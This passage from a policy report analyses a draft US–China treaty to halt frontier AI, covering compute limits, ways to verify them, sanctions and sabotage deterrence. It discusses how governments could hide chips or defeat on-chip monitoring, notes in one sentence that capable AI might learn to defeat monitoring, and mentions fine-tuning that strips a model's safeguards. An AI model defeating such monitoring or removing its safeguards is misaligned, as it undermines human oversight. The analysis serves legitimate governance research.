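| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with advance approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |

The ceiling is low by current standards. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much compute as the ceiling allows, and training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit compute instead. They also left a margin because better methods will make future models stronger for the same compute.

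In the monitored band, a developer would have to show inspectors its code and data and use only methods on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector at the data centre would both have to approve the run in writing. The technical body could make exceptions for safe uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology, even above the ceiling.

Each country would also have 120 days to bring every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, into declared and monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Companies could keep their chips and go on running existing models.

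Limits on compute would not be enough if researchers kept finding ways to train more capable AI with less of it. The draft therefore restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many sites, and on more efficient AI chips. It would forbid people to fund, teach or publish the most dangerous of this work. An American court might object to these restrictions, as judges did in the encryption cases. The draft's main precedent is a 1946 law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone creates it, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that is constitutional.

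Scher and colleagues concede that governments could misuse the power to track chips and researchers. They answer that a superintelligence controlled by a handful of people would concentrate power far more. That answer will persuade only those who think superintelligence is likely to arrive soon without a treaty.

Under the draft agreement, a country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large AI clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. It is hard to see who could make the United States or China do that. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to countries outside the agreement, though people there could still rent monitored chips in member countries. The draft also lets members use force as a last resort against anyone building superintelligence.

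### Methods of verification

No single method works for clusters of every size, so the draft combines several.

| Method | What it could detect | What it would miss | Does it work today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales records | New chips that never reach a declared site | Chips that smugglers moved before tracking began | Partly |
| Registration and inspection | Forbidden training at a known site | Sites that nobody suspects | At large sites, if inspectors stay there |
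| Satellites and power data | Undeclared sites with 10,000 or more H100s | Many smaller sites, and what the chips are computing | Yes |
| Devices on chips | Chips that move or run forbidden training | Older chips, and chips whose owners have tampered with them | Not reliably against a government |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects and research of any size | Small groups whose members keep quiet | Yes, but unpredictably |

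*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips because rogue data centres are hard to detect. Few factories make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to the site where it will run. Chips already in use are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. China also makes some AI chips, so American inspectors would need access to its factories.

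Large data centres are easy to register. Under the draft's timetable, inspectors would monitor every cluster above 10,000 H100s from the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They would take about two years to reach the smallest covered clusters, although the treaty text gives countries only 120 days to find and declare all of them.

Inspectors would then have to work out what the chips are doing. They could rerun a sample of the declared work, or measure power use and network traffic. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so limiting the speed of those connections could prevent large training runs. This would probably work less well for reinforcement learning, in which the chips spend much of their time producing answers, as they do in ordinary use. If inspectors could not be confident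 about what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

A country could also ask for a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. Each country would have to accept up to 20 of these inspections a year. But the Executive Council would have to approve each one by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of their own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the draft uses as a model, avoids this problem because its inspections go ahead unless three quarters of its own council vote against them.

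Satellites can find the largest sites from their size, heat and electrical equipment. Ten thousand H100 chips draw about 7 megawatts, but 1,000 draw only 0.7, which would not look unusual at a factory. A government could hide a larger cluster in an aluminium smelter, so the draft suggests that inspectors visit smelters too.

Monitoring devices on chips could eventually replace many inspectors. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that good ones would take two to five years to develop, and less secure versions might take only months. The tracking software that Nvidia announced in November 2026 may help against smugglers, but a government that controls the building where the chips are kept has far more opportunity to defeat it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that highly capable AI might learn to defeat the monitoring.

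People are the best source of information about secret research, which may leave no trace in sales records or satellite images. The leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, and perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. Inspectors could interview many of them and notice if several disappeared from public life. The draft would require members to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. A small team working with ordinary computers might still escape notice.

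In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) finds workable ways to verify some agreements but expects severe political resistance to detailed checks on AI in weapons. The draft agreement allows lighter physical inspection of sensitive sites, such as those run by armies and intelligence agencies. This makes the agreement easier to accept, but a government planning to cheat would probably do so at one of these sites.

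### How long a hidden cluster would need

A government that hid 1,000 H100s could reach the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in just under 12 days, which leaves little time for anyone to discover the chips. Scher and colleagues assume that training uses half of the H100's 1,979 trillion operations per second. At that rate, the chips together do about 10^18 operations per second and reach the ceiling in a million seconds.

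But the government would gain very little by reaching the ceiling, because anyone can already download models trained with more compute than that. Matching the compute used to train Grok 4 would take 500 times as long.

| Hidden H100s | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 1,000 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 16 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 1.6 years |
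| 100,000 | 3 hours | 58 days |

The best argument that verification could work now is that a government would need at least 10,000 chips to compete with recent frontier models in a reasonable time, and satellites have a good chance of finding a site that large.

Compute limits become less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, if 1,000 chips would take 16 years to match Grok 4 with today's methods, they would take a little over five years with next year's methods and about seven months with those of three years from now. In just over four years, a run of 10^22 FLOP, which needs no approval, would produce what takes 10^24 FLOP today.

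The technical body could respond by lowering the limits, but eventually it would have to monitor home computers. Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, saved about two years' worth of compute at once. The research ban is meant to slow this progress, and how long the agreement lasts depends heavily on whether the ban works.

A cheater could also start from an existing model. Z.AI made GLM-5.3 much better at hacking by training an existing base model further. Someone with a hidden cluster could do the same with any published model, and might need far less compute than the last column of the table suggests.

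### What missile inspectors could count

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. Each side counted the other's missiles and watched them being destroyed. For 13 years, each could also monitor the gates of one of the other's former missile factories. Inspectors there could weigh any vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile, and x-ray some of those vehicles, without needing to enter the factory.

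Inspectors could count AI chips in much the same way, but they would learn less from the count. Any banned missile an inspector found violated the treaty, whereas AI chips are legal and only some of their uses are forbidden, so inspectors have to know what the chips are computing. Nobody can count the copies of a model's weights, or the ideas that make training cheaper. Rebuilding missiles also required a factory and years of work, but a government with 100,000 working chips could start a forbidden training run the day it expelled the inspectors.

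Even with missiles, the two sides argued about things that inspectors could not easily see. The United States accused Russia of testing a missile beyond 500 kilometres, and Russia said its range was only 480. The United States withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019.

### How Plan A differs

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments jointly delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group's researchers think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it enough to prepare. Scher and colleagues would keep their halt in place for decades if necessary, until safety researchers had a years-long record of success. Lifland calls Scher and colleagues' draft "Plan S" and would accept either it or Plan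 A.

Plan A would make AI research public so that no company could hide a dangerous discovery, while the draft treaty would restrict the research. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* favors publication because outsiders could learn which methods are dangerous and help stop their use. But publication would also give better algorithms to anyone with a hidden cluster. The treaty's restrictions would avoid this, but a secret violation is much harder to detect than a known company's failure to publish.

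Plan A also offers better protection than the draft treaty if the deal collapses. Each country would put its newest computers where the other could reach them, so a government that broke the agreement would risk losing the hardware it needed. Under the draft treaty, each country would normally keep its chips at home.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Plan A needs governments to declare about 99% of the world's AI compute. By the project's own assessment, much of the needed work on inspection and monitoring has not started or is behind schedule. If the world had the equivalent of 20 million H100s, the undeclared 1% would be 200,000, which could match Grok 4's training compute in about a month. A satellite would probably spot them at a single site, but not if their owner split them among 200 sites, though the owner would then have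 to learn to train across all of them.

Friedman's other objection, which applies to both plans, is that inspectors can show whether a country is keeping the agreement but cannot give it a reason to continue when its leaders change or it sees a chance to get ahead.

### What published weights would leave in place

A halt would not remove open-weight models that people had already downloaded. Scher and colleagues accept this, and set a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training to stop anyone from greatly improving those models.

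This limit still allows smaller changes. Distilling R1 into a model with 32 billion weights takes about 4 billion tokens. That requires about 8 × 10^20 FLOP (6 × (32 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^9)), less than a tenth of the level at which a developer must report its work. A criminal could use the same allowance to remove a model's safeguards. People could also get more out of an old model with better prompts and software, which the draft does not count as training.

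The hardware rules would not stop anyone from running such models either. The owner of sixteen H100s would not have to declare them, and their 1,280 gigabytes of memory are enough for five copies of the smallest version of GLM-5.3. A halt would therefore do little about attacks that today's open-weight models already make possible.

An international halt could still prevent a stronger successor to GLM-5.3. If a halt had begun in September 2026, attackers would have kept that model, but defenders could have spent years repairing software against roughly its level of ability. Without a halt, defenders have only months before a better model arrives.

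The danger that remains after a halt depends on the best open-weight model published before it. Scher and colleagues assumed in their draft that existing models could not do much to advance AI research on their own, so governments could concentrate on controlling training. That assumption is weaker now that AI helps build new models and open-weight models are only months behind the frontier. If someone published a model that could do frontier research by itself, a halt would also have to control how people used it, which inspectors could not do on private computers.

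### Whether the two governments would agree

Scher and colleagues note that the United States and China agreed in 2024 to restrict AI control over nuclear weapons. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York a system for the two governments to alert each other to serious AI incidents, and kept chip controls out of the talks (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Trump and Xi accepted the idea at the White House later that month and announced a dialogue on AI risks. Neither government is known to have accepted a limit on AI training.

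According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that the US and China expected to share methods for testing models before release and for keeping people in control. He expected the dialogue to advance when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the following week. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the alert channel or what would follow a warning. Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, do not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen. The Free Press Journal calls the status of both the dialogue and the channel unclear.

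Scher and colleagues expect any agreement to develop in stages, with secure communication between officials among the early ones. Later, the two governments would tell each other where their data centres are and give notice of large training runs. Neither government is known to have offered either measure.

Chinese officials take the danger seriously, at least in public. In June 2026 Premier Li Qiang warned of "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology" and of serious consequences if governance fell behind, according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*. But when Amodei proposed slowing down in September, a foreign ministry spokesman answered that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only harm AI governance. In *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), from the state-backed newspaper Global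 Times, Chinese analysts called the proposal an attempt to turn a temporary American lead into a permanent one.

Gao Wen gave a similar answer at the Hong Kong forum on 2 December, saying that China should not restrict development because of "one concern or another" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and the market to set the pace. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not stopped innovation. He also supported compulsory incident reporting and wanted the two countries to agree on what counts as an AI accident. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University was more cautious, warning that developers may not know in advance when a model will exceed the limits they have set for it.

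These men were mostly answering American executives, and Amodei had called for a slowdown along with tighter chip controls and a continued American lead. Beijing might judge an equal ceiling for both countries differently. But the draft treaty would let American companies keep running their existing models, while Chinese developers could no longer train equally large ones. Beijing could fairly complain that this preserved the American lead, although distillation would still let Chinese developers narrow it.

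The United States would object for the opposite reason: Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty gives up the American lead, because American companies could no longer use their extra chips to pull further ahead. The treaty would also hurt investors who have paid for those chips. Trump has said he is reluctant to add guardrails because he wants to preserve American leadership. His next meeting with Xi is expected at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

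## Sanctions and sabotage as enforcement short of war

Without a treaty, a government that wants to stop frontier AI everywhere can still put pressure on foreign developers that continue. The United States has tried milder forms of pressure on Chinese companies, but one of them, Z.AI, published GLM-5.3 nineteen months after Washington restricted its trade. Harsher measures might interrupt a training run but also risk war.

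The table starts with the mildest measure. "Force" here means what it means in the United Nations Charter, which forbids states from using or threatening it against each other.

| Measure | Intended effect on the developer | Does it count as force? |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomatic protest | Its own government restrains it | No |
| Entity List designation | It loses American goods, software and technology | No |
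| Financial sanctions | It loses access to dollars, investors and assets abroad | No, on the usual view |
| Secondary sanctions | Foreign banks and suppliers drop it | No, on the usual view |
| Covert cyber sabotage | Its training fails or runs late | Yes if it causes serious physical damage; otherwise disputed |
| Threat to bomb a data centre | It stops out of fear | Yes, as a threat of force |

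Protests are easy to make and have changed little. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, accused China of taking American developers' intellectual property on an "industrial scale". The State Department then raised the complaint with other governments, Reuters reports. The largest distillation campaign that Anthropic has described ran from May to July. Beijing also protested, without success, against the November rule on rented computing power. Its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures on 17 November, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), but the rule took effect two days later.

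### Z.AI on the Entity List

On 16 January 2025 the Commerce Department added ten companies in Z.AI's group to the Entity List, most of them under the Chinese name Zhipu. Z.AI was the first Chinese developer of language models on the list, according to Geopolitechs' *Zhipu AI*. The Federal Register notice (2025) says the companies advance China's military modernisation through AI research, but gives no evidence. Officials from several departments can add a company by majority vote, but must be unanimous to remove one. A listed developer therefore has less reason to change its conduct, because it can't count on being removed if it does.

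Since then, American suppliers have needed a licence to send Z.AI any item covered by the export regulations, which officials refuse by default. Earlier controls already kept the best chips from every Chinese company, but Z.AI also lost American servers, software and weaker chips, such as the H20, that its Chinese rivals could still buy at times. MLex expected the listing to hurt business confidence too (*Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation*, 2025). Z.AI said it had all the core technology it needed and expected no significant effect (Yicai Global, *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact*).

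Z.AI's record over the next year and a half mostly supports that claim. It kept the chips it had and could rent more, because Commerce did not treat renting as an export. It had Chinese state funding, raised about $560 million from a share sale in Hong Kong in January 2026, and worked with Huawei on Chinese hardware. It still published GLM-5.3, though nobody knows how much sooner the model would have appeared if Commerce had not listed the company.

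A listing restricts what suppliers send to a developer, so Americans could still download GLM-5.3. ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) incorrectly describes a listing as blocking Americans' access to the developer's technology.

Two later measures seem to have hurt Z.AI more. The company missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites an unnamed source who blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation and said the limits on rented computing power could push the release into 2027. Those limits can't explain much of the delay so far, since existing rental arrangements may continue until February.

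Moonshot AI, which is not known to be on the list, may suffer more than Z.AI because it rents most of its computing power abroad. A person familiar with its operations said that losing all of that overseas computing power could stretch the time between major releases from six months to a year or longer. Kyle Chan of Brookings says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that developers that have already adapted to Chinese chips will have a head start. The listing may have prepared Z.AI for the later restrictions by pushing it towards Huawei early.

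### Financial and secondary sanctions

Financial sanctions can go much further than a listing. If the US Treasury blocked a developer completely, American banks would freeze any of its assets they held, and Americans would need permission to do business with it. Many foreign banks would also stop serving it, for fear of losing their access to dollars.

The US government has used a milder version against SenseTime, a Chinese AI company that had been on the Entity List since 2019. In December 2021 the Treasury barred Americans from investing in SenseTime, days before its planned share sale in Hong Kong. The company postponed the sale, found other investors and raised about $740 million before the end of the month, and it still builds AI models.

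Secondary sanctions penalise third parties for dealing with the target. In December 2023 President Biden threatened to cut foreign banks off from American ones if they handled payments for Russia's arms industry. Chinese banks soon began to delay or refuse payments from Russia, yet trade between China and Russia reached a record in 2024. A similar threat against data centres and chip dealers would probably hurt Moonshot badly, but it would do less harm to a developer that trained on Huawei chips and sold mainly in China.

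The November rule already works somewhat like a secondary sanction, because a data centre in Malaysia can lose its supply of American chips for serving Chinese customers. According to press reports cited by The Business Times, Nvidia reacted within days by telling its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, and Moonshot gave up a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

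Such pressure also causes friction with allies. A 1996 European Union law forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions. Many complied anyway when the United States restored its sanctions on Iran in 2018, because they needed the American market more than the Iranian one.

### The threat to punish distillation

On 22 July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned Chinese companies against covert distillation on an industrial scale. He said that if it amounted to theft, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" (Güldoğan, 2026, *US says Chinese companies could face sanctions for AI intellectual property theft*).

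No developer is known to have faced either penalty for distillation by early December. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, found no cases by mid-October, and Reuters later reported that officials had stopped short of punishing Chinese AI companies. In November, Commerce listed Megaspeed and six other companies, including a Singapore unit of Alibaba, but its stated reason was the risk that they would divert chips to unauthorised users, according to Eastland and Diaz, in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. Alibaba denied ever diverting chips.

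A lack of legal power probably doesn't explain the delay. A law signed in January 2023 already provides for sanctions on foreigners who commit significant theft of American trade secrets. But officials would have to argue that the answers Anthropic sells to the public contain such secrets, which is harder than showing that someone stole a model's weights.

In *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) calls for the Commerce Department to list the developers and for Congress to pass a further law against model theft. She argues that this would give the United States more time to develop its own models safely.

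The main argument against sanctions is that Beijing would retaliate. In September 2025 the US Commerce Department extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Ten days later Beijing announced broad export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, motors and weapons. Both governments then suspended their measures under a truce.

China also produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, which chipmakers use. It has suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Beijing could answer new sanctions by letting the suspension end. But it extended the suspension a week after threatening countermeasures over rented computing power, so it does not retaliate immediately against every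 American restriction.

Sanctions would also affect American users. If the Treasury blocked Alibaba, Airbnb's lawyers would have to decide whether the company could keep running Alibaba's Qwen models, even on American servers. David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, accuses the leading closed developers of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competitors. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* reports that Commerce considered listing several Chinese laboratories in 2025, but officials worried about innovation objected and the plan stalled.

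Sacks has also suggested that companies' own defences make government action less urgent. The delays at Z.AI and Moonshot partly support this. But The Business Times reports that Moonshot has begun distilling Google's and Meta's models, so company defences may work only if every leading developer has them.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A developer with a determined government behind it might accept all these costs. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, considered what rivals would do next in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). They expect states to deter each other's attempts at AI dominance by threatening sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear standoff in which each side holds back because the other could destroy it in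 return. Their argument has four steps:

1. A state that built superintelligence first could overpower its rivals, or lose control of the AI and endanger everyone.
2. Its rivals would therefore see the project as a threat to their survival.
3. They could sabotage it before it succeeded, because AI projects are easier to damage than to defend.
4. The state would expect this and would not make the attempt.

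For this to work, rivals must notice the project in time and be able to delay it seriously. The state running the project must know what would provoke an attack and believe it will be left alone if it holds back. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore want governments to explain how they would escalate, to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary uses of AI, and to allow some inspection. They mention air strikes on data centres as a possible later stage but think them unlikely to be necessary.

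If they are right, the United States could halt its own development and still keep China from racing ahead. But China could make the same threat, and has more reason to, since American developers are in the lead. An open-weight model like GLM-5.3 would be an unlikely target, because a developer that gives its model to everyone does not gain dominance from it.

### Objections and replies

Critics doubt that governments could agree on what would justify an attack. The paper's main warning sign is AI that improves itself with little human involvement. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that a rival that waited for that sign might act too late. American developers' models already help build their successors, so a rival would have to decide how much help is too much. Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our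 Best Option* (2025) that deterrence can work without perfectly clear limits, and that governments can clarify them through talks.

Rivals may also see too little of each other's AI progress. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold points out that counts of chips and data centres can mislead, as when DeepSeek's R1 surprised American observers. More aggressive spying could raise tensions. Hendrycks and his co-authors answer that AI companies have many employees and weak security, so foreign spies can learn a great deal. That seems right for a large commercial developer but much less so for a small secret project.

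In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), the forecaster Peter Wildeford doubts that an attack would reliably stop a project. A state can keep copies of its work and spread its computing over many sites. It could also put data centres underground, though *Superintelligence Strategy* objects that this would take years and would not keep hackers out.

Escalation is a more serious problem. Nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an obvious attack, but under MAIM a state would have to attack first, on uncertain evidence, to prevent something that has not happened yet. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of the research organisation RAND point out this difference in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, but this might also make leaders more willing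 to order one.

The threat of sabotage also gives a state a reason to rush its project or hide it. Suppose a project needs 12 months to finish, and a rival discovers it after six and needs three more to prepare its sabotage. The attack would come three months before the project was finished. If fear of sabotage led the state to finish in eight months, the attack would come a month too late. Inspections could reduce this danger by letting states show that they have no such project, but inspections would require much of the same checking as a treaty. States may attempt sabotage anyway, but a government could not rely on the threat of it to maintain a halt for years.

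### What Stuxnet achieved

*Superintelligence Strategy* compares covert sabotage of an AI project to Stuxnet, a malicious program that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in 2009 and 2010. Most researchers attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has admitted it. Albright, Brannan and Walrond of the Institute for Science and International Security estimated in December 2010 that it had destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Iran replaced them within months. The institute later concluded that the attack had slowed the plant's expansion but had not delayed Iran in building up low-enriched uranium.

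American officials estimated that the whole campaign of cyberattacks set back Iran's nuclear program by 18 months to two years, David Sanger reported in *The New York Times* in 2012. In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), Ivanka Barzashka found little evidence of such a large effect and argued that Iran's enrichment capacity had grown over the period. The officials' government had probably helped run the operation, so their estimate is best treated as an upper limit.

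Stuxnet also spread to about 100,000 computers, many of them outside Iran. From 2011 to 2013 Iranian hackers attacked dozens of American financial companies, according to charges American prosecutors brought in 2016. By 2016 Iran had accepted a deal that required inspections and cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,100, removing far more than Stuxnet had destroyed. The United States left the deal in 2018, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites.

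An 18-month delay would matter more in AI, where the American lead is about seven months. But a developer that lost a training run could restart from its last saved version if it still had enough chips. American export controls would make destroyed chips hard for Chinese developers to replace, so physical damage would delay them longer than lost data would.

### Where force begins

Most lawyers do not count economic pressure as force. The states that drafted the UN Charter in 1945 rejected a Brazilian proposal to extend its ban on force to economic coercion. Sanctions can still violate trade agreements, and many governments consider secondary sanctions unlawful because they punish people outside the country that imposes them.

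To decide whether a cyberattack is a use of force, the *Tallinn Manual*, written by a group of international lawyers, compares the attack's scale and effects with those of a physical attack. The group agreed that Stuxnet was a use of force but disagreed about whether it was also an "armed attack", the more serious category that would have allowed Iran to respond with force in self-defence. Sabotage that ruined a training run without damaging equipment is harder to classify. France said in 2019 that a cyberattack with no physical effects could be a use of force, but states have not agreed on this.

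Bombing a data centre in another country is plainly a use of force, and almost certainly an armed attack. The laws of armed conflict would apply, and they forbid attacks on civilian property, which includes a commercial data centre unless it contributes effectively to military action. Training a powerful model is not an armed attack, so it would not by itself give another state a right of self-defence. The UN Security Council can authorise force, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions.

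A threat to bomb, unlike the bombing itself, is short of war, but it can be unlawful even if nobody carries it out. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that a threat of force is illegal whenever the use of that force would be.

### Copies that are already public

None of these measures could have taken back GLM-5.3 once its weights were public. A listing makes it harder to get chips for the next training run, and financial sanctions reduce the money available for it. Sabotage can damage the equipment or spoil a run in progress. But an attack on Z.AI's servers would only shut down its hosted service, and anyone with a copy of the weights could keep running the model.

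Sabotage could remove a model only if it happened before publication and destroyed every saved copy. A developer that feared such an attack would have a reason to publish early, because it could then recover the model from anyone who had downloaded it.
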